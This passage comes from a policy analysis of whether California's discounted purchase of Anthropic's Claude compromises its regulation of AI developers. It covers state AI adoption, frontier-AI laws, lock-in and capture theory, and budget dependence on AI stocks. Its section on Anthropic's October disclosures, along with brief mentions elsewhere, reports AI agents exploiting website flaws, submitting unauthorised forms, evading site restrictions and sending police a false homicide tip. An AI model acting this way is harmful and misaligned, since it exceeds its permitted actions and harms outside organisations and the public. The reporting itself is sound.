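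The new law requires notice only when an employer has relied primarily on AI to fire or discipline someone. A human reviewer must then support the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the personnel file. The worker must receive a description of the data the system used and the name of a person who can explain the decision, according to a CNBC report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). This is the narrower notice Newsom wanted, although the law also contains the ban the unions sought. Much will depend on the meaning of "primarily", because a manager who accepts a system's recommendation after a quick look could claim to have made the decision personally, and the worker might never learn that AI was involved.

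SB 951 could help with the dashboard's biggest weakness by requiring employers to state whether AI caused a layoff. New York already asks this in its layoff notices, and Connecticut passed a similar measure in 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Government Launches AI Job Loss Tracker as Layoff Fears Grow* (2026). The answers will need careful reading, because an executive who tells investors that AI has made the company leaner may be less willing to tell the dismissed employees, and the word "substantially" is open to dispute. The notices cover only large layoffs, relocations and closures, so they will not show when a company cuts a few jobs at a time or stops hiring.

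All four laws impose duties on employers, not AI developers. Newsom could therefore sign them without adding duties for Anthropic as a developer, although some of its customers may have to change how they use Claude.

It is less clear whether the laws bind California as an employer. Some accounts of SB 947 refer to employers and others to businesses, and a state department is an employer but not a business. SB 951 adds to a layoff-notice law that covers industrial and commercial establishments, so it probably does not cover an ordinary government office. One measure in the same package clearly applies to public institutions, but it promotes AI by requiring public colleges and universities to train their students, faculty and staff on it. If SB 947 does cover the state, a department that relied mainly on Claude to decide whom to discipline would need a person to confirm the decision with other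 evidence. Otherwise, state employees would have to rely on their union contracts and civil-service appeals.

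## Other states that buy AI from companies they regulate

Semafor's claim that state capitals face a conundrum holds only if other states increasingly rely on AI products while trying to restrain the companies that make them. There is good evidence that states are using more AI, but it is much harder to show that they rely on it, and few have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models.

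### How far state governments have got with AI

The broadest measure is the *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) by Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology. It rated all 50 states and Washington, D.C. on four stages: readiness (leadership, training and computer systems), piloting, implementation in daily operations, and impact. The nonprofit based its ratings on executive orders, laws, agency reports and news coverage, then let the states review and correct the drafts. The table shows how many governments received each rating.

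| Stage | Early | Developing | Established | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | 8 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Piloting | 10 | 18 | 19 | 4 |
| Implementation | 26 | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Impact | 29 | 15 | 7 | 0 |

Between 2025 and 2026, 18 states improved their readiness rating and none declined. The number rated advanced rose from three to 11. But a state can appoint an AI officer and train its staff without relying on any product. Reliance would show up in the implementation ratings, where Code for America put 26 of the 51 governments in the lowest category. It also wrote that the majority fall between developing and established at this stage, but by its own count only 25 do. California is rated established for readiness and piloting, and developing for the other two stages, so it is not among the seven leaders: Maryland, New Jersey, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Texas, Utah and Vermont.

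The ratings depend heavily on published documents, so a state that writes reports about its pilots will score higher than one that uses the same tools without writing about them. They also count older systems, such as software that flags suspicious benefit claims, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that a state buys anything from Anthropic or OpenAI. Code for America also works with one of these companies. In May 2026, the month after it published the ratings, it partnered with Anthropic on a Claude tool that helps caseworkers interpret food-benefit rules, StateScoop reported.

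Code for America found that states are weakest at measuring results, and few systematically track what their AI systems save or improve. Where it could find no data on impact, it rated the state's capacity to measure impact instead, so the seven states rated "established" may be better at measuring results without having better results. Pennsylvania and Colorado published careful evaluations of their pilots, and North Carolina reports financial gains. Axios' *AI use booms in states, with mixed results* (2026) reports that AI might create more work for government staff in the short term.

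Surveys by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), whose members run state technology departments, show a similar pattern. In 2025, 90% of states were running AI pilot projects but only 25% of the chiefs had dedicated funding for AI, Smart Cities Dive reported. Route Fifty's *Generative AI's state government use ticks up* (2025) reported from the same survey that 82% of employees in the chiefs' organisations used generative AI, up from 53% a year earlier. The 82% is more likely to be the share of chiefs who said their employees used it, because NASCIO surveys the chiefs, not their staff. Some of those offices may have had only a few users. NASCIO also noted that anyone can get the technology, "sanctioned or otherwise", so some of this use involves no state purchase.

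In 2026, AI became state chief information officers' top technology priority for the first time, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). The share with a framework for governing AI rose from 65% to 78%. In November, NASCIO published a separate survey of AI officers in 33 states and territories. Nearly all had policies or guidance on AI, and 83% had a process for reviewing agencies' proposed uses. But 56% had no dedicated AI budget, three-quarters said they were badly short of staff, and only 44% could set statewide AI policy on their own. Just over half could enforce the policies they had.

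Outsiders also have difficulty seeing what AI states use. NASCIO's *Beyond Generation* (2026) reports that 84% of states were documenting their agencies' uses of AI in 2025, while Code for America cites a count of at least 13 states building inventories. Both figures may be right, because a state with only an internal spreadsheet can answer yes in a survey, while a proper statewide register takes much more work.

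### What 600 bills amount to

By September 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted more than 600 AI bills in 47 states, 24% more than the year before, Curi reported. Most bills fail, and an "AI bill" can be about almost anything. In March, Maryland's legislators were considering the safety of AI in schools, toys, hiring and health care, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Like California's workplace laws, such rules would apply mainly to the organisations that use AI, not to its developers.

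Only the few bills that resemble SB 53 and apply to developers of frontier models are relevant to Semafor's claim. New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and Massachusetts is considering one.

### Five states compared

The table compares those three states with Maryland, which made an agreement with Anthropic before California did, and Texas, the only one of the five with a Republican governor. A blank cell means that there is no documented purchase or no published scale, so the state may still buy AI.

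| State | What it buys or receives | Scale | Rules passed or under consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Claude, from Anthropic | Part of the workforce, across several agencies | Bills in 2026 on AI in schools, toys, hiring and health care |
| Massachusetts | ChatGPT, from OpenAI | Nearly 40,000 employees, in stages | Senate bill requiring independent evaluations of models every four months |
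| New York | | | RAISE Act: safety frameworks and incident reports, from January 2027 |
| Illinois | | | SB 315: safety frameworks, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Texas | Free Claude credits for cyber defence, from Anthropic | | 2025 law banning certain harmful uses of AI |

Among the other states, only Massachusetts is clearly both a large customer of a frontier AI developer and a possible source of new duties for it. On 13 February 2026, Governor Maura Healey announced a ChatGPT assistant for the state's entire executive branch, which has 40,000 employees. The Massachusetts Municipal Association said no other state had done this before. GovTech's *Massachusetts Is Deploying an AI Assistant for Its Workforce* reports that employees may choose whether to use the assistant. The state's own page for employees, *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant*, describes a rollout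 over several months that starts with a small pilot. The 40,000 figure therefore counts the employees who should eventually get access, and far fewer may use the assistant.

The state promises that ChatGPT will run in a walled-off environment and that Massachusetts data will not train public models. Even with these protections, CommonWealth Beacon pointed out, the assistant needs the data that benefits processors and motor vehicle registry clerks handle, including medical histories and tax records, to be useful to them. If officials keep sensitive records out of the system, employees will mostly use ChatGPT to edit memos. Access to those records would make it more valuable but also harder for the state to stop using.

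The Massachusetts Senate bill goes further than the Illinois law because outsiders would evaluate the models themselves, not just a company's compliance with its own framework. OpenAI, which supplies ChatGPT to the state, backs a narrower version of the bill than Anthropic does. The contract is probably not the reason for OpenAI's position, since the company opposed California's SB 1047 long before Massachusetts became a customer.

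Maryland's purchase is better documented than most, and it shows how a state can announce an AI project before the work is done. In November 2025, Governor Wes Moore announced a partnership with Anthropic and Percepta, a company whose engineers help organisations build AI systems. Moore said in his office's *Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership* that Claude would go to "a portion of the state workforce" and power an assistant for residents applying for benefits. Anthropic said caseworkers would use Claude to help verify documents, of which Maryland processes more than 150,000 by hand each month.

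By March 2026, the state was describing a more modest role for Claude. Katie Savage, Maryland's secretary of information technology, told The Banner that Claude "won't necessarily be used to process benefits directly" and would serve as a chatbot for state workers. She said Maryland had left an AI assistant out of its relaunched benefits website because there was not enough comfort with using one. The partnership's best-known earlier success was a bilingual Claude chatbot for SUN Bucks, a summer food benefit for children. Maryland and Anthropic both mention more than 600,000 people in connection with the chatbot, but that is the number who received the benefit, and many of them may never have used the chatbot. The Banner credited it with helping 18,000 new families.

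New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a trade news site. In April 2026, New York also extended AI training to its whole workforce of more than 100,000 after a pilot in eight agencies, StateScoop reported. Those employees presumably use a company's AI product, but the training figures do not show which company supplies it.

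Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The state's own use of AI seems limited. Code for America gave it the lowest rating for both implementation and impact, and it got its first chief AI officer, Kader Sakkaria, only in June 2026, according to GovTech's *Illinois’ First Chief AI Officer Is From the Private Sector* (2026). Any conflict between the state's roles as buyer and regulator is probably mild so far.

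Texas uses AI heavily but regulates it more lightly than California. Code for America rated the state advanced for readiness and piloting and established for the other two stages. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 bans AI systems intended for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. The act does not require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks or submit to audits, so Texas can accept Anthropic's help without having to police the company as California does.

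### Why companies charge governments so little

Before California got Claude at half price, the federal government was offered it for much less. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that Anthropic would provide Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1 per agency. GSA said the price would last for up to a year and include technical support. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said the company was "removing barriers" so that government bodies could use the same AI as private firms. Dario Amodei spoke of keeping the country's competitive advantage and serving the public better.

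At $1, an agency needed almost no budget to start using Claude. A year later, it would have to find the money or take the tool away from employees who had got used to it. The offer would have been a good test of whether cheap deals create lasting customers, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon disrupted it about halfway through. The White House considered an executive order to remove the company's products from the entire government, Axios reported. By 1 May, the White House was moving towards reconciling with Anthropic because agencies wanted access to Mythos, the company's powerful new model.

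Neither GSA nor Anthropic appears to have published how many agencies took the $1 offer or how many kept Claude at a higher price. For agencies that signed up at the start, the one-year offer would have ended in August 2026. According to Axios, agencies came back that spring because of the new model's ability. The old discount does not seem to have mattered much.

Anthropic's cyber-defence programme gives free Claude credits and other security resources to state, city, tribal and territorial governments. State officials have reason to want the help. In a survey that Deloitte (2026) and NASCIO published in April, only about a quarter of state security chiefs were very or extremely confident that their information was protected, down from 48% in 2022. But the programme's $15 million would provide only $300,000 per state if it were split equally among the 50 states, with nothing for cities,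 counties or tribes.

The Rockefeller Foundation funded Maryland's Claude work with $825,000 in grants, according to The Banner. The grants spared taxpayers the cost of an experiment, but they also meant that Maryland did not have to decide whether the work was worth that much of its own money.

The companies' public-spirited reasons may be sincere, but a low price also makes commercial sense. A discount can lead to lock-in, and an early sale can lead to others because officials often ask their counterparts in other states what they bought. Anthropic said it hoped its Maryland programmes would serve as a model for other states. Having a government customer can also reassure a bank or hospital that worries about handing its records to a young company.

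But AI companies cannot give their products away as freely as sellers of ordinary software can. Every request to Claude uses computing power that Anthropic pays for, so a popular free service can lose the company a lot of money. This may be why Anthropic limited the federal offer to a year and set a fixed sum for the cyber programme.

OpenAI seems to have set its prices differently in Massachusetts. AllMind AI's *Healey rolls out ChatGPT-powered AI assistant to help 40,000 state workers* describes a three-year contract that starts at $13 per user per month and falls to $9 as adoption rises. The article is a machine-written summary, so it is a weak source for a price. At those rates, licences for 40,000 people would cost $6.2 million a year at first and $4.3 million at the lowest price. Massachusetts would avoid the sudden increase that a California department might face when its discount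 expires. But its officials would have a financial reason to give the tool to more employees, including some who had not asked for it.

### Trying a tool, using it and depending on it

Semafor described politicians as "relying" on AI products, a word that covers very different situations. An agency is trying a tool if it can end the pilot without disrupting its work. It uses the tool routinely once employees use it in their ordinary work and the agency pays for it from its regular budget. It depends on the tool if losing it would interrupt a service or require an expensive rebuild.

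Almost every state is trying AI. Code for America found that many pilots begin with access provided by a vendor, which brings expertise but also influences what the state tests. An agency that starts with a company's general assistant will naturally look for problems that a general assistant can solve.

Routine use is growing, though the evidence for it is patchier. Eleven states have an established rating for implementation, which means roughly that AI is part of several programmes and that named people are responsible for it. States also use generative AI to help buy other things, according to NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025). Among cities, San José has trained more than 1,000 employees since 2024 to build their own AI tools, including one that checks that emergency vehicles are properly equipped before they go out, StateScoop reported. But tools without a dedicated budget are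 often still experiments, and most states had no such budget for AI in 2025. Licence and training figures are also a poor guide to how often employees use AI, since a Massachusetts employee who opens ChatGPT once holds one licence, as does a colleague who uses it all day.

There is little sign that any state depends on a frontier developer. Maryland came close to testing this in March 2026, when the White House was preparing to ban Anthropic's products across the federal government. The Banner asked Savage what would happen to the state's Claude projects. She said that they used no federal money, that Maryland would check whether it still complied with federal rules, and that if necessary "we'll redirect". She added that the state might then have to work with other companies.

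An official whose department could not function without Claude would have had trouble giving that answer. Savage may have underestimated the work of switching, but Claude was not deciding anyone's benefits at the time, so residents would have lost little. But if caseworkers came to rely on Claude for those 150,000 documents a month and the state cut its staff to match, losing the supplier would leave Maryland with a backlog of applications for food and medical care and too few people to clear it.

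## Whether being a customer makes a state a weaker regulator

Officials in Maryland could talk calmly about replacing Claude because nobody's benefits yet depended on it. Managers in a department that did depend on an AI product would have good reason to oppose any penalty that interrupted the service. Researchers have argued for decades about how much such interests influence regulation, but they have studied industries that lobby the government much more often than industries that sell to it.

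### What capture means and how to recognise it

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A company may gain or lose a fortune from one rule, while each member of the public gains or loses only a few dollars. The company therefore has more reason to organise and to offer politicians money and votes. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where many farmers owned trucks, and where railways carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

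Later writers thought this too simple. Sam Peltzman argued in 1976 that a politician who wants votes will rarely give an industry everything it asks for, because angry consumers vote too. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), complained that scholars often diagnosed capture just because a rule suited the companies it covered. They wanted evidence that a policy had moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry had deliberately caused this. A good rule can also suit a company, so by that standard Anthropic's support for SB 53 is not evidence of capture.

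The companies Stigler described mostly wanted protection from competitors. A company supplying AI to the state would probably want something else, such as lighter penalties or a long delay before new duties take effect. Applying his theory to the Claude agreement requires explaining how the sale would affect the decisions of an official who writes or enforces the rules.

### How a sale could soften regulation

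The most familiar explanation is that customers find it hard to switch suppliers. Suppose state departments rely on Claude, and the state finds that Anthropic has broken a rule. Officials might consider suspending the company from state business, but settle for a written reprimand after department heads warn that their work would stall.

Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, in a 2007 survey of research on lock-in, described how companies offer bargains to new customers and charge more once leaving has become expensive. If each of a department's 1,000 Claude users needed four hours of retraining to change products, and their time cost $60 an hour, the switch would cost $240,000, as much as two years of half-price seats. The department might accept a large price rise before leaving, and for the same reason Anthropic might doubt a threat from the state to suspend it.

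But a fine under SB 53 would not interrupt anyone's access to Claude. Switching costs should therefore matter mainly when officials consider excluding a supplier or, if the legislature creates the power, ordering an emergency shutdown.

Relying on Anthropic's expertise could influence the state more subtly. California has to write rules for a technology that few of its employees understand well. Anthropic gives departments free training and help from its developers, so officials get to know the company's engineers and learn from them which risks are serious and which safeguards are practical. When those officials or their colleagues have to draft a rule, they may ask the same engineers for advice. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, called this "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does, without any bribe or promise of a job.

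This could soon matter in California, where the Government Operations Agency may well consult CDT, the department that buys Claude, as it writes its criteria for AI auditors. The agency could also consult Newsom's panel of outside advisers. The panel recommended a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, according to the Lost Coast Outpost report. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud service meant to widen access to AI. CalCompute could help the state build its own knowledge, but the surcharge would tie a public programme's income to how much auditing companies buy.

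Fear of embarrassment may also discourage enforcement. Newsom and senior officials praised the Claude agreement in public. If the state punished Anthropic a few months later, reporters would ask why it had chosen the company. An official who foresees that question may decide that a problem needs more study. This pressure should weaken once Becerra takes over, because he did not announce the deal.

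Finally, government employees may hope to work for the company. They may go easy on it as a possible employer, or take a job there and then lobby their former colleagues. The evidence that they go easy is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, who had worked on 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts. Overall, the results were consistent with the idea that lawyers pursue cases harder to show future employers their skill. But the researchers also found some signs of leniency among lawyers who left for Washington firms that defended clients against the commission.

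### Why a customer might be a tougher regulator

A customer can learn things that are hard for an outside regulator to find out. If the Claude contract contains California's standard AI clauses, the state can inspect security logs without going to court. State employees who use Claude every day also see its mistakes. A caseworker who notices that Claude has invented a rule about benefits has found a fault that may not appear in the company's published reports.

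The state can also stop buying. It has promised Anthropic no minimum order, and its catalogue of general productivity tools has six suppliers. A department can make the threat to leave much more believable by keeping a second product in use.

In California, the buyer and the enforcer work in separate offices, so Bonta has no software budget to protect when he decides whether to sue Anthropic. This separation does less to keep the state's purchases from influencing its rules, because the governor has a role in writing them.

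Governments have long bought from companies they regulate. In September 2016, after regulators had fined Wells Fargo for opening accounts without customers' permission, California's treasurer, John Chiang, suspended much of his office's business with the bank for a year. He stopped buying its securities and choosing it to manage certain state bond sales. In January 2023, Bonta sued the main makers of insulin over its price, although California pays for insulin through Medicaid.

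Electricity is a less reassuring example. In May 2020, California's utilities regulator imposed penalties of about $2.1 billion on PG&E for its part in the wildfires of 2017 and 2018, but suspended the $200 million fine because the company was in bankruptcy. Millions of Californians had no other company to deliver their electricity, so a penalty that damaged PG&E could also have harmed them.

Chiang could hire another bank quickly. California's position with Claude is still much closer to his than to the utilities regulator's. Whether that remains true depends on what departments build with Claude over the next few years and whether anyone maintains usable alternatives.

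### What happened when Microsoft's email failed its government customers

The 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service is one of the best-studied cases of a government depending on a software company with poor safeguards. Hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret code the company used to confirm users' identities. They used the key to forge credentials and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

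The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its analysts had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, and the alert worked because the department paid for a more expensive licence with detailed logs. Customers on cheaper licences did not have those logs. After the breach, under pressure from the government, Microsoft began giving them to more customers at no extra charge.

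The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and private experts, published its investigation in April 2024. It found that the intrusion was preventable and should never have happened, and that Microsoft, whose software ran in much of the federal government, had an inadequate security culture.

Agencies nevertheless kept buying from Microsoft. In November 2024, ProPublica reported that after a White House meeting in 2021, Microsoft had offered agencies free security upgrades and sent consultants to install them. When the free period ended, agencies that wanted to switch faced the cost and trouble of removing what the consultants had built, and many paid to continue. Anthropic's offer of free training and technical help to California is similar enough to be worth watching.

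The case supports both sides of the argument. The customer found a flaw that the supplier had missed and won a useful concession, but it could not credibly threaten to leave. The case offers little evidence about penalties, because the board could only investigate and advise. The agencies' continued purchases do not show that anyone spared Microsoft a fine.

### California's record since the Claude agreement

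California's AI rules became stricter after the statewide Claude agreement of 29 June 2026, the opposite of what one would expect if buying Claude had made the state a gentler regulator. Before the agreement, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed a weakened SB 53. Afterward, he signed the auditing laws, brought forward their deadlines, and promoted a plan for mandatory audits and state shutdown orders.

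This is fair evidence against a strong effect, but it cannot rule out a weak one. AI agents attacked outside organisations in the same months, and the public alarm gave Newsom a powerful reason to act. He might have gone further without the agreement, or done the same.

Of everything in the record, the vendor certifications best fit the worry that being a customer makes California a weaker regulator. They would apply only to companies that sell to the state, so a customer's reluctance to regulate should appear there first, and there is no good evidence that California adopted any. Administrative delay would explain this equally well. The recommendations that agencies owed Newsom by 28 July would help show whether officials proposed a demanding certification that the governor's staff shelved because of the Claude agreement, which would be troubling, or never finished the work, which would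 be a management problem.

### Anthropic's October disclosures

On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. The actions included running commands through basic software flaws, submitting forms it should not have submitted, and getting round restrictions on public data, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). In one case, a Claude model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide.

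Some accounts made this sound more like a break-in than others did. Moon's headline for Engadget was *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) described real form submissions and evasions of site restrictions, from both tests and internal use. Anthropic considered the behaviour less severe than earlier incidents and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

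Other public bodies reacted openly. IANS reported that the disclosures prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems. Fortune reported that month that Philadelphia's police, who had received the false tip, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

California does not appear to have responded publicly to the October disclosures. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected agencies at the request of some of them, so it is not known whether any were Californian. The company said it had notified each one. SB 53 may not have required Anthropic to report to the state, because it defines critical incidents narrowly and the known harm was small. If Anthropic did file a report, the public might not know, because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual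 summary, but it will be anonymised.

As a customer, though, California could ask questions without relying on SB 53. CDT could have asked whether the behaviour might occur in the products that departments use, and whether any state website was affected. It could also have advised departments on giving Claude access to the web. Officials may have done some of this in private. If they did nothing, the argument that buying gives a state better information failed its first good test.

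### Why the suit against OpenAI is a poor comparison

Five weeks after these disclosures, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. California had taken no known action against Anthropic, which looks at first like special treatment for a supplier.

The two companies' agents behaved very differently. METR had already documented a large, coordinated attack on one company in which OpenAI's agents took part. Most of Anthropic's October cases involved evading a restriction on a website, and Anthropic described their impact as minimal. A prosecutor with limited staff would reasonably start with OpenAI even if the state had never bought a Claude licence.

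Timing also weakens the comparison. Bonta took about four months to sue over the Hugging Face breach. At that pace, a suit over Anthropic's disclosures would come in February 2027, so the lack of one in early December is very weak evidence.

California State University, one of the state's largest public institutions, announced in February 2025 that it would provide OpenAI's ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students. The university has its own board of trustees, and neither the governor's departments nor Bonta runs the contract. Still, the state has sued OpenAI, which is modest evidence against the idea that supplying AI to California's public institutions protects a company from state lawsuits.

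A fairer test would compare two companies, only one of which sold to the state, with similar incidents, similar harm and equally good evidence. Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, attacked outside systems earlier in the year, so those cases come closest. If Bonta obtains strong evidence that they caused comparable harm and still does nothing, he should have to explain why.

### Tino Cuéllar's move from state adviser to Anthropic

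Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar has held senior positions on both sides. He was a justice of the California Supreme Court and then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, according to *Who is Tino Cuéllar* (Pho, 2026). After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom asked Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead the expert group on frontier AI. The group published its final report in June 2025.

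Anthropic named Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August 2026 (Dastin 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*), five weeks after the Claude agreement and more than 13 months after the group's final report.

There is no public evidence that Cuéllar discussed this job with Anthropic while he led the group, or that he had any part in the sale of Claude. As an outside adviser, he could recommend rules but not pass or enforce them. His group also supported independent assessment of AI models, which an adviser trying to please the developers would have had reason to omit, and which legislators later left out of SB 53.

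California's politics do not seem to have been the main reason for the appointment either. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, linked it to the company's Pentagon dispute and fights over export controls. Someone who had led an international research institute was an obvious choice for that work.

The appointment could still give Anthropic an advantage in California. Cuéllar knows how the state's advisers reasoned about frontier models, and officials who worked with him may return his calls sooner than a stranger's. This is ordinary influence, and his understanding of the state's concerns may even improve the discussion. The sensible precaution is for officials to publish their meetings with him on the same terms as meetings with any other company representative.

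### Tax revenue is worth far more than the discount

California has a much larger financial interest in AI companies than the Claude agreement. In his 1 December CalMatters column, *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, Walters (2026) described politicians trying to get tougher on AI while the state budget depends on proceeds from AI stocks.

Official figures support his point about dependence. In May, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, reviewed the administration's new revenue estimate, which was about $16 billion higher over three fiscal years than the January estimate. Almost all of the increase came from income tax, which enthusiasm for AI and the related stock market boom were driving up.

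*IPO helps state income taxes soar in November* (Sisney, 2026) cites a Legislative Analyst's estimate that Anthropic's stock market flotation brought the state roughly $1 billion in November through income tax withheld from pay. That was about 9% of the $10.7 billion the state collected in personal and corporate income taxes that month.

The Claude agreement is tiny by comparison. Suppose 200,000 public employees each had a half-price seat and used another $20 of Claude a month. At public prices, the yearly bill would be $72 million after a $24 million discount. The tax from Anthropic's flotation would cover that bill for almost 14 years. Actual orders are probably far smaller, since nobody has announced a rollout on this scale.

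The tax gain might be smaller than officials hoped, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in June in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs*. Employees usually owe income tax on company shares when they receive full rights to them, which at many start-ups happens only when the company goes public. But some companies give employees full rights earlier or let them sell shares before going public, which moves some of the tax to earlier years. Wealthy shareholders can also put off tax on the gain by borrowing against their shares instead of selling them. Dobler (2026), in *Anthropic-IPO*, warned that windfalls of this kind leave the budget more vulnerable.

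A fall in share prices would hurt badly. In its November forecast, the Legislative Analyst's Office expected a deficit even though revenue was growing. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, set out the office's figures:

| What happens to the stock market | Projected deficit |
|---|---|
| It begins to slow in 2027 | $2 billion by the end of fiscal year 2027–28, growing to $15 billion a year by 2028–29 |
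| It crashes abruptly | $35 billion a year by 2028–29 |

Yu also reported that Newsom's last budget relied largely on revenue from the AI boom to delay major cuts to health care. A governor in that position might avoid any rule that could frighten investors. A $1 million fine would not worry investors much, but a cap on AI-led research might, because part of a company's share price may depend on the hope that its models will soon build better ones.

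Newsom published the panel's recommendations, including that cap, on 18 November, the same day as the budget forecast. So fear for the state's revenue did not stop him from promoting a plan that investors might dislike. He will be out of office when the legislature votes on it. Becerra, who must propose a budget by 10 January, left the cap out of his list of promises. Either concern about revenue or his usual caution could explain the omission.

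This makes it harder to attribute any leniency to the purchase. If California is lenient with Anthropic, it may be protecting its tax base, which would give it a similar reason to be lenient with OpenAI, Google and every other company whose shares make Californians rich. Leniency caused by the Claude agreement should instead favour the state's suppliers over companies that sell it nothing.

### What evidence would show capture

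Good evidence would connect a particular decision to the purchase. It could take several forms:

- a message in which an official delays or weakens a rule to protect the Claude agreement
- a staff recommendation to penalise Anthropic that superiors rejected because departments needed the product
- a discount or free service that Anthropic offered on condition that the state drop a proposal
- a clear pattern of milder treatment for suppliers than for other companies with similar violations

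None of this has become public. Anthropic and the state have agreed on several bills, but that is too weak a substitute because they began agreeing before the purchase.

The lack of evidence that the agreement weakened regulation is only moderate evidence that it didn't. The agreement was little more than five months old in early December, and California had not publicly accused Anthropic of breaking SB 53, so officials had not yet had to decide whether to enforce the law against a company that supplies the state. California's public-records law also exempts the governor's correspondence. Journalists can ask CDT for its emails about the contract, but they may never see what the Governor's Office wrote about bills affecting Anthropic.

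CDT could make the question easier to answer by publishing a plan for working without Claude for a month. A department that had tried the plan would know how much a suspension would disrupt its work, and Anthropic would know that the state could keep working through one.

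## Newsom's expected 2028 presidential run: donors, unions and voters

Tax revenue and the Claude agreement would give any governor of California some reason to be cautious with AI companies. Newsom may also run for president, and if he does, he will want donations from people who work in the industry as well as votes from people who are afraid of it.

### Where the candidacy stood in early December 2026

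Newsom had not declared his candidacy. On 12 November he said he would decide by early January, after talking with his family, according to *Newsom To Decide On 2028 Presidential Bid By January* (2026), the Sacramento radio station KFBK's summary of a Fox News report. His term as governor ends on 4 January, at about the time he expects to decide.

In September Newsom told CNN "I wouldn't run if she ran", referring to Kamala Harris, the former vice president and 2024 Democratic nominee. Curi counted Harris among the contenders that month, so Newsom's expected campaign still depends partly on her.

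Newsom's travels look like a candidate's. In May he talked about AI at a conference of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. In September he went to South Carolina, which Johnson described as the first state to vote in the 2028 Democratic primary. He made his November statement at a United Nations climate summit in Turkey, a trip his office had announced in *As Trump leaves America’s seat empty, Governor Newsom leads California delegation* (Governor of California, 2026).

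A week later he presented his expert panel's AI safety report in Washington, although only the legislature in Sacramento can turn it into state law. *Huge* (AJ, 2026), a post in a newsletter for Newsom's supporters, quoted him calling the report "a template for how we should be doing it federally as well". He could have been speaking as a presidential candidate or as a governor who wants Congress to copy his state.

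Under federal law, a person becomes a candidate after raising or spending more than $5,000 on a campaign. Before that, people may "test the waters" by travelling and commissioning polls, so Newsom can do much of this without declaring his candidacy.

### What is known about donors

Newsom took political contributions from AI industry leaders for years and largely protected their interests, according to NBC News Clone's *Gavin Newsom takes a populist turn on AI*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News story from late May 2026. The story's main example is his 2024 veto of SB 1047. It doesn't give the donors' names or the amounts and dates of their contributions, so readers can't check whether any contribution came close in time to one of his decisions.

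In May 2021 Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, gave $3 million to Newsom's campaign against a recall. Hastings joined Anthropic's board four years later. Anthropic was a few months old when he gave the money, so the gift is not evidence about the Claude agreement, but it does mean that a director of the company had once been among Newsom's biggest backers.

Neither the NBC story nor Semafor's July item names Anthropic as a donor to Newsom. That is weak evidence that nobody at the company has given, because neither outlet published a list of donors. Campaign finance filings would settle the question. Federal committees must report the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200, and California publishes contributions to state campaigns in its Cal-Access database.

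Donors from the AI industry also disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026, Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A donor from Anthropic might therefore ask Newsom for stricter rules.

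Technology companies' spending on legislative races may matter more for California's next AI laws than any money given to Newsom. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that technology companies backed at least nine Democrats who won seats in the state legislature in November, as the industry tried to get ahead of regulation. Those nine will vote on any bill to carry out the November safety plan, and Newsom will no longer be in office to sign it.

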